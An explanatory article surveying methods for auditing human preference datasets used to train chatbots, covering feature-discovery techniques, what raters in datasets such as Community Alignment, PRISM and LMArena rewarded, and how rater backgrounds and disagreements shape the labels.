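Movva and colleagues measured how well the features predict raters' choices using AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair in which A won than to one in which B won. Guessing gives 0.5. The 32 features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766. The table's last column shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

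| Dataset | Features | Whole embedding difference | Reward model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

A few nameable features predict votes on LMArena almost as well as a reward model does, but on HH-RLHF they miss most of what a reward model can learn. Finding only harmless-looking features in HH-RLHF is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the dataset is harmless. At least half of the gap on HH-RLHF comes from the embeddings, which limit any method that uses them.

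A second test used reasons that some Community Alignment raters had written for their choices. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged whether the rater's reason matched any of the pair's four active features. It found a match for 60.4 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for four randomly chosen inactive features. For example, one rater chose a bike-tour answer because its list format made the route easier to understand, and the top feature was about lists. But GPT-5 was told to ignore direction, so praise for discussing AI would count as a match for "does not discuss AI." The test therefore shows that the features often concern what raters noticed, but not that the method correctly identifies what they liked.

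The features also seem fairly stable. On HH-RLHF, changing the embedding model or the random starting point led to similar lists. Three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 features that predicted choices and rated all of them interpretable and 41 helpful.

### Asking a language model for principles

Another approach skips embeddings at first and asks a language model why a rater might have chosen an answer. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed an earlier training method called constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers using a written list of principles, or constitution. They start with the judgments and look for the constitution that best reproduces them:

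$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}(p_o,\, p_M(c)) \quad \text{with } |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the raters' choices, and $p_M(c)$ stands for the choices model M makes when it follows constitution c, which has at most n principles.

Because the software can't try every possible constitution, it has a language model read each pair with its label and propose principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output." The software groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and has the model apply each principle to every pair. It discards principles that don't help reproduce the labels or that apply to less than 10 percent of pairs, then ranks the rest by the number of correct choices minus the number of incorrect ones. The 10 percent threshold is adjustable, but it could exclude principles about values that rarely come up. Movva and colleagues found a feature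 about abortion in only 4 percent of PRISM pairs, and a principle that applied so rarely would be discarded at that threshold.

A constitution is hard to test on a model that already agrees with the raters, since the model would make the same choices without one. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed the labels in AlpacaEval, a dataset of human comparisons. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27 percent of the time without a constitution. When given a constitution of principles derived from 65 pairs, it agreed on 66 percent of 65 new pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so a poor score can result from how the model applies a constitution rather than from what the constitution says.

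Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the top ten features from each method on each dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of raters' choices, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When both sets were in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI did better in the joint regression on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with eight significant features to four. It tended to produce broad principles, such as answering with specifics, and missed the sustainability feature. Movva and colleagues conclude that the two methods can complement each other.

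In a follow-up tool, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measure traits one by one. The traits can come from a curated list or from Inverse Constitutional AI. A language model marks which answer in each pair shows more of a trait, and the tool computes

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much more often raters choose that answer than they would by chance, so it is 0 if they choose it half the time and 1 if they always do.

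A common, mild taste can have the same strength score as a rare, intense one. If a formatting trait is relevant to 40 percent of pairs and raters favor it 60 percent of the time, κ is 0.2 and strength is 0.08. If a religious theme is relevant to 10 percent of pairs and raters favor it 90 percent of the time, κ is 0.8 and strength is again 0.08. An auditor interested in values should look at relevance and κ separately.

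### Starting from the answers or from reasons

*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) chooses features without using preference comparisons. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and proposes yes-or-no statements about it as candidate features. After removing duplicates and statements true of fewer than 5 percent of texts, the software selects features one at a time, each time picking the one that most helps a second language model predict the words of the texts. The idea is that a good set of features should help reconstruct the data.

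To apply this to preferences, Bravansky and colleagues used the software to extract features from 1,000 chosen answers in each of two datasets. GPT-4 then rated answers on each feature, and a simple model learned to predict choices from the ratings. With 50 features, the model predicted 68.1 percent of choices correctly on HH-RLHF and 67.9 percent on Stanford Human Preferences. A model using 14 features written by experts scored 68.9 and 65.9 percent. With only 14 of the software's features, the model roughly matched the experts' features on Stanford Human Preferences, at 65.8 percent, but scored 65.5 percent on HH-RLHF, where even 50 features fell slightly short. Because the software drew features only from chosen answers, it could easily miss a topic that raters nearly always reject, which is a pattern an audit should find.

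Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, start with reasons. The reasons come from a language model rather than from raters. Their method has five stages:

1. The software samples pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option.
3. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with two named ends, such as public and private.
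4. It judges which option in a pair is higher on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns these judgments into scores.
5. A regression finds the direction in the embedding that best predicts each dimension's scores.

The method then uses a person's choices to estimate how much they care about each dimension. In two preregistered experiments, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, each making 20 choices. The named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than the same number of random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

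The method did much worse at describing chatbot answers. Its fifteen dimensions, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, covered only 6 percent of the variation among answers, or 14 percent of what the best possible 15 directions would cover. The dimensions might still include what raters care about, since most variation between answers may not matter to anyone, but Wojtowicz and colleagues haven't shown this, because they didn't run an experiment with people on these answers.

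In one version of the film experiment, participants could confirm or remove the model's guesses about their tastes. This didn't make its predictions more accurate, but participants preferred the resulting summaries. People can find a description of preferences convincing even when it predicts no better, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on reviewers' judgments that a feature is interpretable or helpful.

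### What the methods can miss

None of these methods can show why raters chose an answer. Movva and colleagues caution that their features only correlate with choices, and Findeis and colleagues note that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well.

The problem is worse when a method examines features one at a time, as Movva and colleagues do for their win-rate effects, apart from controlling for length. Suppose raters care only about lists, which beat prose 73 percent of the time. In pairs where one answer frames the problem as individual and the other doesn't, suppose the individual answer is the list 80 percent of the time and the prose answer otherwise. Individual framing then wins

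$$0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.269 \approx 0.64$$

of these pairs. Its win-rate effect is about +28 points, although the raters are indifferent to framing. A regression that included both features would give framing no effect, because the other 20 percent of pairs separate the two. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, do hold the other discovered features constant. Even this can't help when two features always occur together or when one of them isn't on the list.

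Estimating a single effect per feature also hides differences between prompts. The sustainability feature was active both for the outfit question and for one about why remote work is growing, where lower emissions from commuting are a plausible part of the answer. Adding the prompt to the embedding barely improved predictions on average, but on HH-RLHF, letting prompt and answer interact raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that groups the data by topic, estimates each feature's effect within each group, and keeps effects that have the same sign in two halves of the data. This could show whether raters reject a topic everywhere or only where it's out of place. The sign check is weak on its own, though, since a feature with no effect would pass it about half the time.

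Another difficulty is that a feature's name can combine two traits. One Community Alignment feature is "offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of concrete, practical details." Raters who reject such answers may dislike spirituality or may just want practical advice, and the regression can't separate the two reasons. One model writes the name, including which trait comes first, and another model from the same company checks it, so the check could miss errors that both models tend to make.

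Language models have leanings of their own. Wedgwood and colleagues applied the same kind of sparse autoencoder to choices made by three models. All three preferred answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes to answers that focused on flexibility and uncertainty, while human raters leaned the other way. On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 agreed with users' preferences only about 30 percent of the time. Recognizing a feature is easier than judging which answer is better, so these disagreements don't prove that the feature names are wrong, but they give auditors a reason to have people with different views check any name that refers to a value.

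Wedgwood and colleagues also found that the most predictive features were the hardest to name. Of 32 features from the standard sparse autoencoder, 18 had reliable names, and together they predicted GPT-5.1's choices with an AUC of 0.61. Features from a network trained to predict the choices reached 0.81, but at most six had reliable names.

Statistics can correct some of a language model's habits. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, ask a model how two items differ and then estimate two probabilities for each feature:

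$$P(\text{mentioned}) = \sigma(f(\Delta) + c), \qquad P(\text{first item wins} \mid \text{mentioned}) = \sigma(\Delta + b)$$

Δ is the true difference between the items on that feature, and f grows as Δ gets larger in either direction. The term c captures how readily the model mentions the feature, and b captures any bias toward the item it reads first. In a test on 200 artificial cover letters, the method recovered every feature the researchers had planted. But if a model consistently mistakes one feature for another, such as deference for politeness, the estimate of Δ includes that error, and the correction doesn't remove it.

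Movva and colleagues also limited their analysis to English prompts so that they and their reviewers could check the results. This excluded most of Community Alignment. They expect the method to work in any language that the embedding and naming models handle well, but haven't tested this.

Finally, a method that analyzes differences between two answers can't find a value that both share. If every answer to the question about the distant job treats it as the user's own decision, subtracting the embeddings removes that framing, so it won't appear on the list of features, however strongly the finished chatbot expresses it. Developers can check for this before they pay any raters, because the first two steps of Movva and colleagues' method need no labels. If no feature distinguishes individual from family-centered advice, developers can generate more varied answers before collecting comparisons.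 But someone has to think to look for that difference, because the software can't list what the answers leave out.

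## What audits have found in widely used datasets

Zhang and colleagues looked for values missing from models' answers, using two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which put more weight on reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as environmental protection, tolerance and a say in public decisions.

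The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom," and chose among four short answers to each. For most requests, two answers were at opposite ends of a scale and a third was balanced. The fourth was a default answer, which Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote without instructions about values. Zhang and colleagues also had 21 models answer the same requests.

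In every country, people's choices varied widely on both scales. Nearly all of the models' English answers fell in the secular-rational, self-expression corner, where they matched only 41 percent of people. The other 59 percent scored lower than every model on at least one scale.

These figures cover only choices among the three answers written to differ. Participants picked the fourth, default answer 61 percent of the time in the United States and 35 percent in India, with the other countries in between. Zhang and colleagues excluded those choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other answers and would have skewed the scores. Including them shifted the results toward self-expression, but people remained evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational values.

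### How the pool of answers limits the labels

Developers usually get candidate answers by running one model several times with some randomness, or by running several models. Zhang and colleagues ran each model four times on the same request. On average across models, only 15 percent of these sets of four included a traditional answer, and 30 percent included one that expressed survival values. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these shares to 60 and 53 percent.

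Zhang and colleagues then tested how much the pool matters for training. They used PRISM's prompts but replaced its raters with GPT-4o, which always chose the more traditional answer. They trained a small Llama model on these labels with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then had GPT-4o judge whether its answers were more traditional than the original model's. A score of 50 percent would mean no change.

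| Source of the candidate answers | Trained model judged more traditional |
|---|---|
| One model, run repeatedly | 49% |
| PRISM's original 21 models | 56% |
| One model, asked for diverse values | 81% |

Raters who always wanted traditional answers could therefore have taught the model very little by choosing among PRISM's original answers. GPT-4o both chose the answers and graded the result. This may affect the size of the scores, but GPT-4o did both for all three pools.

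Community Alignment uses the third approach. For the first question in each conversation, Llama 3.3 wrote one default answer and three answers meant to represent diverse values. For later questions, all four were meant to be diverse.

Movva and colleagues found that the labels in PRISM and Community Alignment could measure different preferences because raters chose between different kinds of answers. Raters for both datasets got the same invitation to talk about something that reflected their values. But PRISM's answers differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question, while Community Alignment's differ in content, such as luxury versus budget travel or optimism versus criticism. PRISM is therefore better suited to learning how people want a chatbot to handle an argument about abortion than to learning which values they want in its travel advice.

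### What raters rewarded

Movva and colleagues analyzed seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems. The table sorts some of their findings by kind. An effect of −48 points means prose answers won only about a quarter of the time against equally long answers with lists. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the answers differed on the feature.

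| Kind | Dataset | What the answer does | Win-rate effect | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Community Alignment | Uses prose, not lists | −48 | 16% |
| Style | LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Style | HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| Style | PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| Style | PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
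| Emphasis | Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Emphasis | Community Alignment | Offers cultural or spiritual reflection, not practical detail | −25 | 27% |
| Framing | Community Alignment | Gives practical suggestions, without ethical or systemic critique | +36 | 24% |
| Framing | Community Alignment | Promotes traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | +17 | 20% |
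| Framing | Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out social critique | +12 | 10% |
| Whether to answer | LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Whether to answer | PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Whether to answer | HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |

Community Alignment has the most effects that look like values. Taken literally, they suggest that raters want practical help, trust authority, prefer good news and have little patience for religion or the environment. Whatever the raters' reasons, training on these labels systematically rewards a model for leaving ethics out of its advice. The raters may not hold the values these effects suggest, and sustainability is the best case for testing whether they do.

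### The sustainability case

Sustainability had the largest effect of any topic in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues doubt that raters were hostile to environmental protection, since 75 percent of them identify as center or left-leaning. They also read the pairs and found that sustainability usually had little to do with the request, as with the question about formal outfits.

The political evidence is fairly weak. Movva and colleagues analyzed only English conversations, which came from American raters and some of the Indian raters. Zhang and colleagues report that in the finished dataset, 33 percent of American raters place themselves on the left, 25 percent in the center and 17 percent on the right, while the rest give no position. Of those who gave a position, 78 percent are in the center or on the left, but centrists may not care much about the environment. The size of the effect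 also varies with raters' politics, so relevance can't be the whole explanation.

The rest of the feature list supports the relevance explanation better. Raters marked answers down for emphasizing almost any theme:

| Theme the answer emphasizes | Win-rate effect |
|---|---|
| Sustainability | −34 |
| Community and social ties | −20 |
| Technology | −19 |
| Money and economics | −14 |
| Luxury and exclusivity | −10 |
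| Well-being and relaxation | −10 |
| Education | −6 |
| Arts and creativity | −5 |

People might dislike answers themed around environmentalism, technology or luxury because they asked for help with something like a website and got an answer built around a cause. A dislike of environmentalism alone gives them no obvious reason to dislike the other two. This explanation is likely because Llama 3.3 was told to represent diverse values in four replies, and a model given that instruction for an ordinary request will tend to give each reply a theme.

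Sustainability may have done so much worse than the arts because it was off the point more often. It may also have come with more moralizing, as in the outfit answer, which began by telling the user that sustainability "should be at the forefront of fashion choices." Raters who shared that view could still have disliked being lectured.

The default answer offers another explanation. Suppose raters of Community Alignment favored it as strongly as Americans did in the YouGov survey, choosing it 61 percent of the time, and were indifferent among the other three, choosing each 13 percent of the time. Suppose also that one of those three emphasizes sustainability. If each comparison pairs the chosen answer with one of the rejected answers at random, the sustainability answer wins

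$$\frac{0.13}{0.13 + 0.87 \times \frac{1}{3}} \approx 0.31$$

of the comparisons it appears in. That is a win-rate effect of about −38 points, even though these imaginary raters have no opinion about sustainability.

However, only the first question in a conversation had a default answer. The typical rater completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, so first questions make up roughly 40 percent of comparisons. If sustainability answers won half their comparisons on later questions, the overall effect would be about −13 points. The default answer could explain part of the −34-point effect, but probably not most of it, especially since Indian participants chose the default less often. Estimating the effect on later questions alone would test this.

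None of these explanations makes the pattern safe to train on. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could carry the penalty over to questions where the environment matters, and they suggest collecting answers to guard against this. For sustainability, this would mean adding requests about home heating or farming, with some answers that discuss the environment and some that don't.

### Other effects that may not reflect values

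Because Movva and colleagues controlled only for length, other effects in Community Alignment could have similar explanations. The +36 for practical suggestions is the clearest example. The feature's name combines being practical with avoiding critique, and a rater who wanted only practicality would produce the same number. The feature also overlaps with others. The winning outfit answer was practical and didn't mention sustainability, so that one choice counts toward both effects.

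The overlap is only partial. When Movva and colleagues put the ten strongest features from Community Alignment into a single regression, all ten remained statistically significant predictors of choices. But in a dataset this large, an effect can be significant even if it is much smaller than when the feature is tested alone.

The +17 for traditional, cautious choices that respect authority is even harder to interpret, but caution probably explains more of it than tradition does. Caution is often just good advice, and raters also gave +13 to answers that recommended preparing gradually before acting. Answers that emphasized tradition, history or cultural heritage lost about 6 points, when they should have gained if raters had wanted more traditional values in general.

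The penalty for cultural or spiritual reflection is hard to interpret because, as described earlier, these answers also lacked practical details. Even the preference for lists may partly reflect whether the answer did what the person asked. A related feature, at −35 points, covers prose that doesn't use an outline or letter template. Someone who asked for a letter and got an essay had good reason to reject it.

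The preference for optimism is more likely to reflect raters' values, because leaving out criticism doesn't obviously make an answer more useful. But if the criticism was one of the themes that Llama 3.3 added to make its answers diverse, raters may have found it as irrelevant as the thrift shops. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need pairs of answers to questions where social criticism is directly relevant, such as a request for the arguments for and against a new highway.

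### Neutrality and refusal

PRISM's raters often discussed abortion, religion and war, and they wanted the chatbot to engage with these topics without dominating the conversation. Their strongest preference by far was for an informative answer of several sentences over a refusal or brief acknowledgment (+44 points). They also favored substantive information about abortion (+11) and neutral discussion of religion (+9). They penalized definitive opinions, but they penalized a refusal to give any opinion more.

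This is a fairly clear norm about how to discuss contested questions. Someone who thinks one side of the abortion debate is plainly right could object to it, as could someone who thinks a machine shouldn't discuss abortion at all. The details are less certain than the general pattern. In PRISM, a "neutral, impersonal tone" without first-person opinions has an effect of +5 points, while a "neutral, informational tone" without personal opinions has an effect of −8. The two features must differ in some way that their names don't capture, so it makes sense to read the pairs before drawing conclusions from one row of a table.

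On LMArena, visitors mostly rewarded formatting and compliance. Refusals had the largest effect, and cautious, noncommittal answers lost 21 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that the refusing model had usually been right to refuse. Often the user had asked for sexual or degrading fiction, and the model that wrote it won the vote.

Movva and colleagues found that answers avoiding sexual content lost 14 points, and they tested whether voters were only punishing unhelpfulness. The effect persisted after they controlled for refusals, and it didn't change when they removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal, so at least some voters wanted the content itself. They checked few other effects in the audit against a specific rival explanation.

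### Datasets that reward opposite things

The features come from a separate analysis of each dataset, so a feature called "informal" in one may not match a similar feature in another. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues chose twelve general features and had GPT-5 mini go through 10,000 pairs per dataset, marking which answer in each pair showed more of each feature. They left out any feature that appeared in less than 5 percent of a dataset's pairs.

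Several preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly favored an informal tone, while PRISM's raters disliked informality more than any other feature tested. A critical stance that stressed harms and negative consequences helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment. In these cases, Reddit and LMArena generally showed the opposite preference from HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment.

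The datasets also split on safety. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training, answers lost 34 points for going along with a harmful request. In the preference data mixture used to train Tülu 3, answers gained 10 points for fulfilling requests that violated content guidelines instead of refusing them.

These reversals don't necessarily mean the raters had opposite values. On Reddit, people joke for an audience that votes partly on how entertaining the joke is, whereas PRISM's participants were asking a machine about subjects they cared about. In part of HH-RLHF, raters picked the more harmful answer and the dataset treats the other one as preferred, while LMArena's visitors could ask for anything and vote for whichever model provided it. Criticism may also mean different things in different datasets. On Reddit it often means telling the poster they are wrong, and in Community Alignment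 it can mean bringing up injustice in reply to a request for travel tips.

Developers often combine datasets, and a pair's origin then usually becomes hidden context. Movva and colleagues caution that opposite preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways. How formal the finished chatbot sounds could then depend on how many pairs the developer happened to take from LMArena and how many from PRISM.

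### Audits with a fixed list of values

Earlier auditors started with a list of values and looked for them in the data. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) searched nine journals in philosophy and related fields for papers on human values and grouped the values into seven categories, including one for well-being and peace and another for justice and human and animal rights. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF. Their agreement on a trial set of 200 was 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

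Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. People checked 500 of its decisions and found 84 percent correct. In all three datasets, the most common category was wisdom and knowledge, and the least common was justice and rights. Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets favor useful information over social and civic values, and worry that models trained on them may handle ethical questions poorly.

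But the results for HH-RLHF barely differ between chosen and rejected answers:

| Category | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice and human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

The last row could hardly have shown a rater preference for answers about justice, which would appear as a higher share among the chosen answers. The method classified each answer together with the conversation that led to it, so a question about buying a slave counts as justice and rights however the chatbot replies. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens, roughly 100 words. Because the two versions of a conversation are the same up to the final answer, it may have read identical text for both when the conversation was longer.

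*Value Imprint* therefore measures what people talked about with the chatbot rather than what they rewarded. The other two datasets couldn't have revealed a preference either, because Obi and colleagues used only the first of the two answers in each of OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, and the instruction dataset Alpaca GPT-4 has just one answer per instruction. A classifier that measured the stance of each answer separately could come closer to measuring the values themselves. When Bhatia and colleagues measured the stances of chosen and rejected answers, they found them similar.

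The small share for justice is still useful to know, because raters have few chances to show how they want a chatbot to discuss rights if almost nobody in a dataset asks about them. Reading by hand, Obi and colleagues also found individual problems, such as a chosen answer that responded to a question about making society "less beneficial to women" with a joke about renaming women.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) used a fixed list based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values to code statements about how an AI model should behave. PRISM's 1,500 participants had written these statements, each a few sentences long, before their conversations. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of the statements, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. Participants disagreed about whether chatbots should have more or fewer safety guardrails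 and whether they should seem more or less human.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale changed the list to fit the statements. They added categories for simulating a human and for seeking a relationship with the user because participants kept raising these topics. They left out requests about brevity and language style, which they considered too specific. Two people coding the same statements agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49.

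Wojtowicz and colleagues call the two approaches "bottom-up" and "top-down." A fixed list misses whatever isn't on it, but it lets researchers compare datasets in the same terms and notice when something is absent. Zhang and colleagues noticed the absence of traditional answers only because they started with a scale that had traditional values at one end.

Both approaches have trouble with truthfulness, the value that PRISM's participants requested most. They meant different things by it, with some wanting sources, others expert opinion and others unpopular views. Movva and colleagues doubt that text embeddings capture whether an answer is correct, so a preference for accurate answers in PRISM could easily be missing from their list of features.

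## Who the raters are and how far their preferences differ

A win-rate effect is an average over raters. The −34 points for sustainability in Community Alignment could reflect a shared taste, with nearly everyone mildly avoiding the topic, or a majority who strongly avoided it outvoting a minority who sought it out. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if they know which rater made which choice, and many datasets don't record this.

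### From forty contractors to 75 countries

When one of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors picked the more cautious answer, no one could tell from the label whether the contractor valued caution or was following OpenAI's instructions. Kirk and colleagues write that most earlier datasets used small or biased samples of raters, drawn from narrow crowdworking or technology communities, and gave little information about who the raters were. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also name university students as a source of raters.

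Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to fill this gap. In late 2023 they recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, at £9 an hour. For Britain and the United States, they requested samples of at least 300 people that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Most of Prolific's other workers live in Europe and North America, so elsewhere the researchers ran 33 separate country studies with quotas that gave each world region a similar share. Participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample still skews White, Western and educated, and 89 percent of participants were at least somewhat familiar with language models.

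Participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect," which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100 that participants didn't see. The scores show how strongly a person prefers one answer over another, but two people who like an answer equally may score it differently.

Groups differed in what they asked about. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether participants' backgrounds predicted their choice of topic. About 11 percent of the associations were statistically significant, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. A dataset with few American raters would therefore probably contain fewer comparisons about abortion, whatever the raters' views on it.

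Groups also ranked the models differently. One model rose seven places among participants from Africa, and another fell seven places among those from Asia. But random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

A simulation gives clearer evidence that the choice of raters matters. Kirk and colleagues let 100 people from the American sample pick one model for everyone, then checked how much the rest of the sample liked it. A model chosen by 100 men suited the sample less well than one chosen by a representative group of 100. A group of 100 White participants chose slightly better than the representative group for the sample as a whole, but worse for its non-White members. Even the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45 percent of the time when it appeared among up to four answers.

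This experiment compares whole models, so it can't show which features or values the groups disagreed about. Formatting, refusals and similar features accounted for only 6 percent of the variation in PRISM's scores.

### Which preferences vary between groups

Community Alignment records each rater's country, age, gender, education and politics. Movva and colleagues used this information to test whether groups of raters responded differently to the features the study had found. For each feature, they fit one regression with a single effect for everyone and another that let the effect differ by group, then checked whether the second improved predictions of raters' choices by more than its extra parameters alone would explain. The table lists every feature that passed this test after a correction for multiple tests.

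| What the answer does | Preference varies with |
|---|---|
| Uses prose, not lists | Age, education, gender |
| Drafts text in prose, without an outline or letter template | Country |
| Promotes traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | Country |
| Recommends gradual preparation before acting | Country |
| Emphasizes sustainability | Country, politics |
| Doesn't emphasize technology | Country, education, politics |
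| Offers cultural or spiritual reflection, not practical detail | Education, politics |
| Gives practical suggestions, without ethical or systemic critique | Education |
| Prioritizes well-being and relaxation | Gender |
| Doesn't emphasize community or social ties | Politics |
| Doesn't discuss food | Politics |

The pattern looks sensible. Politics is associated with spirituality, sustainability and community, while the preference for prose over lists is associated with age, education and gender but not politics.

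However, Movva and colleagues report only the strength of the statistical evidence, not which group liked a feature more or by how much. In a large dataset, the evidence can be strong even when the difference is small. For example, two groups might each judge 10,000 pairs, with one choosing the sustainability answer 33 percent of the time and the other 36 percent. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tries, but both groups would still choose the other answer about two-thirds of the time.

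The test also assumes that comparisons are independent, although a typical rater made 67 of them. If a few very active raters on the left strongly prefer spiritual advice, their individual tastes could show up as a political difference. And because the analysis covers only English conversations, the country comparison is mostly between raters in the United States and English-speaking raters in India.

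The questions may differ too. Raters started their own conversations, and PRISM shows that people from different backgrounds bring up different topics. If raters on the left ask about farming or energy more often, answers about sustainability will more often be relevant to their questions. They could then reject such answers less often even if both groups would make the same choices on the same questions. To show that the groups hold different values, researchers would need to give both groups the same pairs of answers.

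### The estimate that 18 percent prefer prose

Movva and colleagues also measured how much individuals differ, whatever group they belong to. They used a random-slopes model, which gives each rater a separate coefficient for each feature:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{j,a} z_j + \gamma \ell_\Delta), \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim N(\beta_j,\, \tau_j^2)$$

Here j is the feature and a is the rater. The second expression assumes that raters' coefficients follow a bell curve with mean β and standard deviation τ, so a large τ means that raters differ a lot.

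The researchers fit a regression for each rater and recorded the uncertainty of each coefficient. They then estimated τ from the variation among coefficients that remained after allowing for this uncertainty. Without that allowance, a rater who judged only a few relevant pairs could seem to strongly prefer prose by chance.

For prose instead of lists, the mean is −0.37 and τ is 0.42, by far the largest τ of any feature. The share of raters with a positive coefficient, meaning that they prefer prose, is the part of the bell curve above zero:

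$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.37}{0.42}\right) = \Phi(-0.88) \approx 0.19$$

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Movva and colleagues report 18 percent, and the small difference is probably rounding. The figure assumes that preferences follow a bell curve and isn't a count of raters who chose prose. If raters fall into two distinct groups in their formatting preferences, the true share could be quite different.

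By the same calculation, about 10 percent of raters seem to favor answers that emphasize sustainability (mean −0.28, τ 0.22), and about 11 percent seem to favor cultural or spiritual reflection (mean −0.26, τ 0.21). So most raters seem to have leaned against sustainability to varying degrees, while a small minority leaned toward it.

Individual tastes in formatting seem to be stable. Movva and colleagues estimated a rater's own coefficient for prose from up to 16 conversations, and this improved predictions of that person's choices in other conversations. AUC rose by only about 1 percent, but a coefficient that reflected only noise wouldn't have helped. This shows that the preference persists, but not whether it is a habit or a value, since both can persist.

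Movva and colleagues suggest personalizing features like this one but not political ones. Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, likewise don't recommend that models adapt to all preferences, though they want datasets to be able to represent them.

### Why raters disagree about the same pair

The cleanest way to study disagreement is to show several people the same two answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; not the Zhang of Community Alignment) analyzes two datasets collected this way. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Not counting cases where everyone's preference was slight, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so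 its raters would have appeared to agree more than they did.

The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of causes. Three of them then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each, with moderate agreement. A pair could have several causes. These were among the most common:

| Likely source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
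| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals that differ in approach | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between raters reflects individual taste or ambiguous requests rather than mistakes. For example, two models were asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One wrote 356 words about factors to consider, and the other wrote 53 words saying that it depends on the person. Raters who disagreed about which answer was better probably wanted different amounts of help.

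That would suggest that most disagreement has little to do with values, but the list has no category for values. In one of its examples of differing refusals, the prompt asked why Latinos are privileged. One answer said that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other rejected the premise. A rater's choice between these could easily reflect a view about race. The researchers also inferred the causes by reading the pairs rather than by asking the raters, so they could see that two answers differed in length but not whether the rater cared about length.

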